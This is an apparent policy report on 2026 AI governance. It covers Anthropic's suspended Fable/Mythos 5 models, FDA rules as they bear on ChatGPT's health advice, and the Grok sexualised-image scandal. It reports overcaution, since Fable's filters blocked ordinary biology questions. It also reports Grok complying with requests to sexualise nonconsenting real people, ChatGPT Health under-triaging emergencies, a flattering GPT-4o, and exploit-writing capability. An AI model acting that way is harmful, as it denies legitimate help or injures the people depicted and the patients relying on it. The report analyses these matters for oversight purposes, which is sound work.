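Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common way to score how serious a jailbreak is. The score would depend on how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack the technique allows, how little effort it takes, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the June finding would score low on how much an attacker gains. An agreed scale might have led the Commerce Department to ask for a repair instead of a shutdown. But all three partners sell Claude through their cloud services, so they have a commercial interest in keeping it available.

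#### A release decision without a settled procedure

Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with a transparent and fair process. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* also identifies the lack of a set process for government approval as the episode's most important lesson. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, while the company was also in dispute with the Pentagon. According to DW, the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so its concern was not limited to Anthropic.

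Customers now have to plan for such orders. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. A hospital that used Fable 5 only to draft letters might have to check its staff's nationality because the model could be used to attack computer networks. Another option would be to keep a second model ready, which would probably be cheaper and would also help during ordinary outages.

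### Who gets Mythos, and who decides

At launch, Anthropic gave the Glasswing partners Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity filters lifted. It planned a separate programme for a small number of biologists, who would get the model without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filters still on. A vaccine researcher could then ask about viruses without also getting help with hacking. This is close to how reviewers judge a task-specific system, because Anthropic looks at a known user with a stated purpose.

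Biologists outside the programme had to wait. Anthropic says it chose to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because getting the filters right first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad. On August 7 Anthropic announced new filters that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, mainly by allowing questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Anthropic still did not consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research or drug development.

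The delay seems defensible for the great majority of users, who got a better model two months sooner than if Anthropic had waited for the new filters. It is harder to defend to someone whose blood test results Fable 5 would not discuss in June because its filters handled her question almost as if it came from a virologist.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program had enrolled its first participants by early September, all from US organisations, according to paddo. A laboratory in Lyon or Nairobi studying the same disease as one in Boston would have had to use a weaker model. Anthropic may have had little freedom to admit foreign organisations, because it ran the programme in partnership with the US government, which had just shown that it could cut off foreigners' access entirely.

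Security staff also had to wait for Mythos, because Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program did not yet include it when the company released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1. Anthropic recommended Opus 5 for security work that Fable would not do. One member of the programme complained online that Fable was still unusable for writing rules that detect intruders. This is only one person's account, but writing such rules requires describing attacks in detail, which is what the filters look for.

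#### Dependence on Anthropic's judgement

Anthropic writes the rules for the filters, decides which applicants to trust and sells the model. If the filters keep blocking someone's legitimate work, that person can send feedback or apply for verification, but Anthropic's help page mentions no way to appeal to anyone outside the company.

Two of the filters also protect Anthropic's business. The company blocks distillation because competitors could release a copied model without safeguards, and it limits help with building advanced AI because models can now speed up their own development. These are serious reasons, but the filters also help enforce terms of service that already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models. An outside reviewer would find it easier than Anthropic's own staff to ask whether a given block prevents harm or competition.

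Vetting can also fail by admitting someone who lies or whose account a criminal later takes over. A careless admission could matter a great deal, because the model behind Mythos 5.1 wrote working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts in a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser. The test was run without some of the browser's usual protections.

Claude Security avoids some of these problems. It scans a company's code for weaknesses and suggests repairs for a person to review. It runs on Mythos 5.1, but any customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it. Customers get the stronger model's findings but can't ask it for anything else. Anthropic has in effect built a task-specific system on top of its general model, and reviewers can test that system against a defined task. This approach would be harder to copy in biology, where researchers can't say in advance what they will need to ask.

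### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic kept this arrangement when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the two are still the same model and that Mythos differs only in its more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says both verification programmes were recently expanded, and security teams can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2 itself.

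The filters now lower measured performance only slightly on one kind of harmless work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its filters on and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The 0.7-point gap is much narrower than the 5.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but the tests contain different tasks, so better filters may explain only part of the change.

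A diverted request can still go to a much less capable model. In most of Anthropic's own apps, Fable 5.2 passes flagged biology requests to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, which also handled them in June. A programmer whose harmless request triggers the cybersecurity filter therefore gets an older model than Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday work. Anthropic presumably prefers a fallback that is less able to help an attacker.

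Anthropic has relaxed the storage rule more than the filters. It still keeps data for 30 days by default, but it is developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that runs automated monitoring on conversations stored on the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, eligible business customers can use Fable 5.2 with zero data retention. For those customers, Anthropic gives up the stored record that it described in June as a defence against complex attacks.

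## ChatGPT and medical advice: regulation by intended use

Poor answers to health questions do not stop a release under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the safety of medical products, which can include software, but only if they are intended for a medical use. By OpenAI's count, more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, but the company says its health feature is not for diagnosis or treatment. Whether the FDA could still review the product depends largely on how much weight that statement carries in determining its intended use.

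### How software becomes a medical device

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, as quoted in FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions". The definition also covers articles intended to cure, ease, treat or prevent disease, or to affect how the body works. The maker of a device may have to notify the FDA before selling it, follow quality and labelling rules, and report injuries.

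The intention that counts is that of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling, and it has to be "objective". Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, the FDA can infer it from the company's statements, from the product's design and from the circumstances in which the company distributes it. Those circumstances can include the company's knowledge that people use the product for something it neither labels nor advertises. (EU law has a similar concept, "intended purpose".)

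The FDA added product design to its rule on intended use in 2021. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer* (2021) warned makers of consumer goods that a product's composition could now count as evidence against them. In its published reasons for the rule, the FDA rejected the view that only promotional claims matter, because a seller could then escape regulation by omitting the claims or adding a false "not for human use" statement. It cited a case about people who sold unlabeled balloons of laughing gas outside a rock concert, in which the court thought buyers could learn all they needed to know from the setting. In another case, about surgeons' gloves, a court considered who bought the gloves and how they used them.

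These precedents fit ChatGPT imperfectly. Many concern sellers who hid their product's main purpose, whereas people do use ChatGPT for essays and spreadsheets. The Supreme Court also declined in 2000 to decide whether a product can have an intended use that its seller never claimed, although four dissenting justices thought it could.

The rule makes an exception for devices that the FDA has already authorised or exempted from premarket notification. The maker of such a device does not become responsible for a new use merely by knowing that doctors have adopted it. OpenAI could hardly rely on this exception for ChatGPT, which has no such authorisation and whose users are mostly not doctors.

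The FDA can also regulate one function of a product as a medical device without regulating the others. It could therefore regulate ChatGPT's advice about chest pain but not its help with wedding speeches.

### The exclusions revised in January 2026

In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. On January 6, 2026, the FDA issued new guidance on two of them, general wellness and clinical decision support. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual for the agency to make such substantial changes without inviting public comment. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, presented the documents as a way to promote innovation in AI. They contain almost nothing specific to AI, though the decision-support guidance lists "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a maker might describe.

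#### General wellness

Software is not a device if its maker intends it to encourage a healthy lifestyle and it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Under the FDA guidance, an app that plays music to "manage stress" qualifies for this exclusion, but a product whose maker claims it helps treat an anxiety disorder does not. Makers may mention some chronic diseases if they use approved wording. For example, they can say that breathing exercises "may help living well with" migraine.

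Regardless of its wording, a product falls outside the policy if its interface or functions refer to specific diseases, guide treatment or prompt a particular medical action. It may suggest that a user see a professional, as long as it doesn't name a disease or call a reading abnormal.

#### Clinical decision support

Software that helps health professionals make decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

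- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation independently.

The main change in January concerned software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA will no longer enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. The agency still regards software for urgent decisions as a device, because the doctor has no time to check the reasoning.

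The decision-support exclusion does not cover software functions that give recommendations to patients or caregivers. The FDA wrote that these functions "meet the definition of a device", though it may choose not to enforce the rules against some of them under its other policies.

### The test applied to four products

| Product | What the maker offers it for | Who acts on the answer | Likely position |
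|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared software that finds irregular rhythms in heart tracings | Diagnosis | Doctor | Device |
| ChatGPT, asked about chest pain | Help with almost anything | Patient | Outside FDA review in practice |
| ChatGPT Health | Supporting medical care, but not diagnosis or treatment | Patient | Unsettled |
| Hospital tool on the same model that suggests possible diagnoses | Supporting doctors' decisions | Doctor | Not a device if it meets all four conditions |

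#### The cleared diagnostic tool

"Cleared" means that the FDA has reviewed the maker's evidence and allowed the product onto the market. The heart-rhythm software analyses a signal and produces a diagnosis, so it doesn't meet the conditions for decision support. Deleting the word "diagnosis" from the packaging would change little, because the software has no other use. For a product like this, the maker's claims, the design and the actual use all indicate the same purpose.

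#### A general chatbot asked about chest pain

Suppose a 58-year-old man tells ChatGPT that his chest has felt tight for an hour and asks whether he should go to hospital. Neither exclusion covers ChatGPT's answer, because the question concerns a possible disease, the man is not a health professional, and the decision is urgent. The FDA treats software that identifies possible heart attacks from test results as a medical device, even when a doctor uses it.

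ChatGPT is not reviewed as a medical device because OpenAI does not offer it for diagnosing chest pain. If another company sold the same model as Chest Pain Checker, its product would almost certainly be a medical device. The two products would differ only in name and marketing, so someone with chest pain could type the same message into either one, get the same reply word for word and make the same decision about going to the hospital.

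The FDA could try to close this gap by relying on OpenAI's knowledge of how people use ChatGPT. More than 40 million people a day ask it health questions, according to an OpenAI report cited in Smithsonian Magazine's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Health Can Understand Users' Medical Data and Provide Personalized*. But that figure covers everything from exercise to strokes, so it shows that OpenAI knows people ask about health in general but is weaker evidence that it knows they ask for diagnoses.

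#### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, the day after the FDA published its guidance. The feature is a separate space within ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* describes uses such as understanding recent test results, preparing for a doctor's appointment, planning a diet and comparing insurance. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a ‘Dedicated Space’ for Medical Questions* reports that OpenAI keeps these conversations apart from other chats and promises not to train its models on them.

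Diet and exercise advice fits the wellness exclusion, and comparing insurance is not medical. Explanations of test results are harder to classify. An explanation of a high blood sugar result would be of little use if it never mentioned diabetes, but naming the disease can take a product outside the wellness policy. The decision-support exclusion doesn't apply either, because the user is a patient rather than a health professional.

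OpenAI says the feature is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". pharmaphorum's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health portal* doubts that this statement will calm worries about harmful advice. It may not settle the legal question either, because the FDA's position in 2021 was that a company cannot disclaim a use that the evidence shows it intends. A design that draws on a person's medical records is better evidence of a medical purpose than a general-purpose chat box. Still, helping someone understand a test result is not necessarily diagnosis, and the FDA has not publicly classified the feature.

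#### The hospital tool

A hospital might use the same model to suggest possible diagnoses to its doctors based on a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results. The FDA's guidance lists a very similar tool among the functions it will not regulate. The tool would become a medical device if the hospital used it to read scans or raise an alarm for sepsis.

The condition that doctors be able to check the basis for a recommendation may be harder to meet. In one of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics suggests what to do after a mammogram. It still counts as a device, partly because doctors don't know enough about those cases to tell whether the results apply to their own patients. A hospital that builds on OpenAI's model will know far less about its training data. The FDA accepts other ways of meeting the condition, such as showing which guideline supports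 each suggestion, but citing a guideline doesn't prove that the model based its suggestion on it.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that if the tool is a device, the FDA makes its manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished product and does not treat testing of the underlying model as a substitute. OpenAI could therefore supply the model for a regulated product without seeking clearance for the model itself.

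### Good answers from the model, poor decisions by its users

If the FDA reviewed a chatbot for patients, it would have to decide whether to test the model alone or people using it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) found a large difference between the two. In the Oxford-led study, 1,298 people in Britain received descriptions of medical problems drawn from ten scenarios. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any source they liked, such as a search engine.

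| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either task. Some left out important symptoms, and others received the right suggestion among several but did not adopt it. Neither standard medical exam questions nor tests in which another model played the patient predicted these failures.

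The study is limited because its participants read about an illness instead of having it. Someone in real pain may describe it more fully, or may panic and describe it worse. The study also used models from 2024, and current ones know more medicine. But most of the loss occurred in the communication between the model and the person, so better medical knowledge alone would not remove it. Good follow-up questions from the model might, but GPT-5.4 asked for missing information less often than its predecessor.

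The first row of the table also shows that the models named a relevant condition nearly every time but chose the right level of care only slightly more than half the time. This is a concern because knowing what level of care to seek is more useful to a man with chest pain at midnight than knowing the name of his condition.

#### An evaluation of ChatGPT Health

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested the tool's advice on how urgently patients need care. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York wrote 60 cases across 21 areas of medicine. They ran each case in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms, and collected 960 answers.

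ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but it told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two when they needed an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change if a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, usually towards less urgent care. Messages directing people to crisis help appeared less reliably when a patient described a specific method of suicide than when they described none.

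OpenAI told the Guardian that it welcomed independent research and continually updates the model, but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. That objection is fair, because the researchers supplied complete cases written by clinicians, while a real user might have a longer conversation in which the danger becomes clear. However, the Oxford trial gives some reason to expect worse results in real use, since ordinary users made worse decisions with the models than the models did alone. A trial of ChatGPT Health with real users would answer the objection better than either study.

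The point about updates is also true. A test result from February may not describe the model people use in December, which could be better or worse. OpenAI has the conversations and the staff to repeat the test after each update, and publishing those results would be a stronger reply.

The 52% figure measures missed emergencies, but a useful review also has to measure how often a chatbot wrongly sends people to hospital. Otherwise, a developer could eliminate missed emergencies by having the chatbot send everybody there. Suppose, with invented rates, that one in 1,000 of the 40 million people who ask about health each day is having an emergency. A chatbot that misses a tenth of those 40,000 emergencies fails 4,000 people a day. If it also wrongly sends 1% of everyone else to hospital, that adds about 400,000 people, ten times the number of real emergencies.

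### The FDA's position in late 2026

When the January guidance came out, Makary told Fox Business that software that simply provides information could do so without FDA regulation. His remark is the plainest statement of the agency's attitude to general chatbots, but an interview doesn't bind the FDA, which has had an acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, since at least August.

On August 18, the FDA released a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper rates a function's risk on two scales: how far the software directs or takes action, and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) contrasts a score for the risk of future heart trouble with an instruction to seek emergency care. Telling the man with chest pain to wait until morning would rate near the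 top of both scales.

Several of the FDA's concerns apply to ChatGPT even though the paper is about devices. Patients may be less able than professionals to judge whether an answer is reliable. A conversation can also become more directive as it goes on, moving from general information to advice without any single message where the change happens. For example, someone might ask what causes a tight chest, then describe her own symptoms, and finally ask whether she can skip the hospital.

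The FDA is considering an evaluation loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo benchmark tests of its knowledge, communication and safety. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for instance by running the software alongside normal care without letting it affect any patient. The Oxford results suggest that, for a tool meant for the public, the second stage would need to include members of the public. The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

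None of this applies to ChatGPT unless one of its functions is a device, and the FDA avoided that question. According to Covington, the agency acknowledged that "some or all" of the generative AI functions now appearing in healthcare may lie outside its focus, but did not specify which. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it changes no policy and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Formal policy could still be years away, since the FDA took several years after a 2019 discussion paper to issue its first guidance documents on AI devices.

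#### Mental health

The FDA has come closest to addressing chatbots as counsellors through its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. The committee first met in November 2024 to discuss generative AI devices in general, and in November 2025 it considered those for mental health. At that time, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health. It asked the panel about a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression, and then about riskier variations, such as selling it without a prescription or offering it to children.

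The hypothetical maker said its chatbot treated depression, so the intended use was already clear. Companies can avoid declaring a medical use by describing their products differently. Under the wellness guidance, a chatbot that promotes relaxation is probably not a medical device, while one that treats an anxiety disorder is. Neither description covers a general assistant that a lonely person starts to use as a therapist. The committee could advise on how to test a declared treatment, but that advice does not require OpenAI to test ChatGPT in the same way.

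### Should a widely used health function count as a device?

One argument for regulation is that similar products are treated unequally. A start-up that sells a symptom checker to 10,000 people may need FDA review, while ChatGPT can answer the same questions for millions without it. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT for medical advice, and it has built a feature that reads their medical records. If a disclaimer is enough to avoid review, every maker of a symptom checker has a reason to call its product a general assistant.

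Opponents can reply that encyclopaedias and search engines have answered medical questions for years without being classed as medical devices. A rule based on what users do would turn any general tool into a device once enough people asked it medical questions. Developers might then refuse health questions, which would most hurt people who can't afford a doctor. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that "device" should not include functions outside the statutory definition, and that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment. The Chamber represents companies that make devices and AI models, so stricter rules would cost its members money, but the risk of delay is real.

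How much patients would lose depends on whether chatbots help them more than the alternatives do. The Oxford trial found no advantage over the sources people would otherwise have used, which weakens the argument from access, at least for the models of 2024. The argument still has some force because the trial measured decisions about possible illness, not whether someone understood a prescription or knew what to ask a doctor.

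The case for regulation is much stronger for telling a particular person whether to seek care now than for health information as a whole. Such advice is directive, a mistake can kill, and reviewers can test it against cases with agreed answers, much as they would test a task-specific system. Explaining what cholesterol is has none of these features. The FDA already has a policy for reviewing one function of a larger product, so it would not need to approve all of ChatGPT.

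Regulating urgent advice only in ChatGPT Health could backfire, because OpenAI might close that separate space and answer the same questions in ordinary chat, where it would have less information about the patient and face less legal risk. Regulating urgent advice wherever ChatGPT gives it would remove that incentive, but the FDA would then have to decide when an ordinary conversation had become advice.

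Until the FDA decides, injured users' main recourse is to sue, and some people have already sued, alleging dangerous medical advice. OpenAI could reduce the need for such suits now by having clinicians review a sample of real conversations for missed emergencies and needless referrals to hospital. It used a similar sample to test GPT-5.4.

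## Grok: one model on a social network and in a separate app

Grok is an AI assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which at the start of 2026 also owned the social network X. People could use Grok's image tool on X, in the Grok app or on the Grok website. From late December 2025, users generated huge numbers of sexualised pictures of real people, including children. X restricted the tool on the social network about two weeks after the surge began, but reporters could still get such pictures from Grok. British law similarly let the online safety regulator investigate X over pictures that Grok posted there, but not the separate app over the same kind of pictures made in private.

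### How the pictures spread

xAI had introduced an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content in the summer of 2025, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026). In December it opened image generation and editing to all users, according to a lawsuit that Rankin (2026) describes in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*.

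Grok has a public account on X, and when someone asked it to alter a photograph that a woman had posted, it published the result there. One 31-year-old saw users asking Grok to strip her to a bikini but was not worried, because she assumed it would refuse. Nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating on X, as The Nightly's *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos of women* reports.

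Interest in Grok's images surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson found in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X from that day until January 8, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues at the New York Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, classified a random sample with AI assistance and extrapolated the result to the 4.6 million images from a slightly longer period, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. AI Forensics'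 *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) had earlier reported a smaller count, as had the researcher Genevieve Oh, whose figures appeared in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
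| CCDH | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or about 3 million in 11 days |
| CCDH | The same 20,000 | Sexualised images of children | 101, or about 23,000 in 11 days |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours of posts | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |

The results differ partly because the groups used different definitions. CCDH included underwear and swimwear, so Musk's bikini picture would have counted. None of the groups measured how many of the people shown had consented. CCDH's figure for children comes from only 101 pictures. Sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging ages from pictures adds further error. AI Forensics found that 2% of images, sexualised or not, showed someone who looked 18 or younger.

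All these counts cover only what Grok posted publicly on X and leave out whatever people made privately in the app or on the website.

### Which restriction reached which product

On January 8, X limited Grok's image creation on the network to users who paid for certain features. On January 14, it announced that nobody, paying or not, could use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. It also announced further limits in places where such content is illegal, without naming those places. xAI also offers its models to other companies through a developer interface, which the coverage of the January restrictions does not mention.

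| | From January 8 | From January 14 | Findings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's public replies on X | Paying users only | No real people in revealing clothing | Mostly ignored requests for bikinis, but made leotards and one-piece swimsuits |
| Grok app and website | Not covered | Not covered | Still made sexual images in private |
| Developer interface | No restriction reported | No restriction reported | No test reported |

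Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* likewise noted reports that the separate app still undressed real people after January 14.

Nine Reuters reporters ran the most detailed test, described in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. They gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They told it that the people shown were friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented. In mid-January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, and in 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable. In late January, it complied with 29 of 43. With so few requests, the fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance, and Reuters could not identify a cause.

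ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same prompts, so their developers evidently had safeguards against such requests. The reporters did not ask for nudity or explicit sex acts, so their results don't show whether Grok would have refused those. The published account also doesn't include whether they used the app, the website or a private chat on X.

In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit AI-generated pictures still available on Grok's platform. Some of the pictures may have been old, so this is weaker evidence about the safeguards than a new test would be.

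X's January restrictions presumably applied only to the Grok account, leaving the underlying model able to make the same images elsewhere. That was a quick way to stop so many images being posted publicly, but a user whom X refused could still make the picture in the separate app and upload it to X. OpenAI, by contrast, withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o by replacing the model, which changed every conversation at once. A developer that restricts one product has to repeat the work for every other product that uses the same model, and a reviewer has to test each of them.

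### Why regulators could reach X more easily than Grok

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on very large online platforms, including X. Bellissens (2026) explains in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* that Articles 34 and 35 require X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its services. Those risks include the spread of illegal content. X had been building Grok into the network since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026).

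The European Commission could therefore investigate how X had deployed Grok without ruling on whether the model itself was safe. It opened its case on January 26. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) limits the new investigation to Grok's functions within X.

Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports under the DSA assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle identifies three variants of Grok and concludes that it is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. If the Commission agrees, platforms will find it harder to leave a built-in model out of their reports. Her category of related systems might also cover versions of Grok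 that run outside X, though the Commission has not said so.

#### The gap in British law

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12. The Online Safety Act broadly covers search services, services that publish pornography, and services where users can see one another's content. Ofcom (2026) explained on February 3 that this scope leaves out much of what chatbots do.

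If a man asks Grok to undress a colleague in a photograph and Grok posts the picture on X, other users can see it, so X must take proportionate steps to prevent this and remove such pictures quickly. Those duties don't apply if he makes the same picture in a chatbot that neither searches the web nor lets users share with one another. Ofcom can then act only if the picture is pornographic, and only over whether the service keeps children out. It therefore could not investigate the separate Grok service for creating illegal images, although it was considering a case against xAI over age checks.

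The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, was less constrained. On February 3 it began investigating both X and xAI, covering Grok's development as well as its deployment. Its case concerns the use of people's personal data, including photographs, so it does not depend on whether anyone else saw what Grok produced.

#### Blocks and consumer law

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, and the Philippines blocked it too. Blocking the whole assistant stops the abuse, but it also stops harmless uses such as translating a letter. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X announced its restrictions, even though Reuters was still getting sexualised pictures from Grok in late January.

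In the United States, California's attorney general ordered X and Grok on January 16 to stop generating explicit images of people without their consent. Thirty-five state attorneys general wrote to xAI to ask how it would prevent such images. On November 23, Oregon and Virginia sued under their consumer protection laws. According to Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, Oregon accuses the companies of misrepresenting Grok's safety features, hiding known risks and acting unconscionably. The Virginia attorney general's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* also accuses the company of falsely assuring X's users that their images would be safe. These claims concern how a business treats its customers, so the states don't need to show that Grok is an online platform.

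| Authority | Subject | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | X's handling of the risks from Grok | Undecided on December 3 |
| Ofcom | X's duties on illegal content | Open, with no provisional decision by October 14 |
| Information Commissioner's Office | Use of personal data by X and xAI | Opened February 3 |
| California | Explicit images made without consent | Investigation continuing in February |
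| Oregon and Virginia | Safety claims and design of Grok and X | Sued November 23 |

Ofcom has narrowed its investigation of X to focus on illegal content, which includes child sexual abuse material. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that some accounts with no proof of age could reach pornography on X, and that X fixed this when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the duties that specifically protect children from harmful content, without making findings. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

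### New rules on making the pictures

Britain already prohibited sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent. Since February 6, 2026, creating or requesting one has also been a crime. This applies to users of both X and the Grok app, but it does not give Ofcom the power it lacked over the app.

The EU went further by changing its AI Act, which also sets separate duties for general-purpose models. The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not ban such image tools. The Council and the European Parliament each added a ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Since December 2, companies may not offer an AI system in the EU for making child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. They also may not offer a system that lacks reasonable safety measures to prevent such uses, according to the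 Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026).

Because the rule requires safety measures, the ban covers a general assistant such as Grok, even though nobody designed Grok only to undress people. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) adds that for a general system the ban covers only the part that generates the forbidden content. A company could therefore switch off or repair image editing and keep the rest of its assistant. The rule also applies wherever people use the system, so it covers private use of the app, which was outside Ofcom's powers.

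The ban may not cover some of what happened in January, because it concerns realistic images of intimate body parts or sexually explicit acts, whereas CCDH and AI Forensics also counted images of people in swimwear or other minimal clothing. National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing it, but members of the European Parliament have complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lack a proper framework for doing so, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are the best answer when the EU has yet to enforce the DSA against X.

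### Users' misconduct and the company's design

The company has put the responsibility on users from the start. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes an early January warning from X's safety account that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as for other illegal posts. After the November lawsuits, the company called sexual content involving minors abhorrent and said that people who tried to make it had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said that it had promptly tightened its protections and kept adjusting them, and that it wanted offenders prosecuted.

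Users who asked for these pictures bear responsibility, and some may have worked hard to get round the safeguards. But the Reuters reporters asked in plain words, often adding that the person would be humiliated, and Grok usually complied. The company's account therefore doesn't fit the evidence for the kind of picture they requested. It may fit better for nudity or images of children, which Reuters did not test.

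Oregon and Virginia go further and allege that the weak safeguards were a business choice. According to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), Virginia's complaint accuses the companies of removing standard safeguards and marketing spicy mode to win users for a lagging product. No court has ruled on this, but a SpaceX stock market filing quoted in PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* lists spicy mode among features "designed to generate" less reserved output. A developer could offer an adult mode without a tool that undresses strangers by allowing invented characters and refusing photographs of real people.

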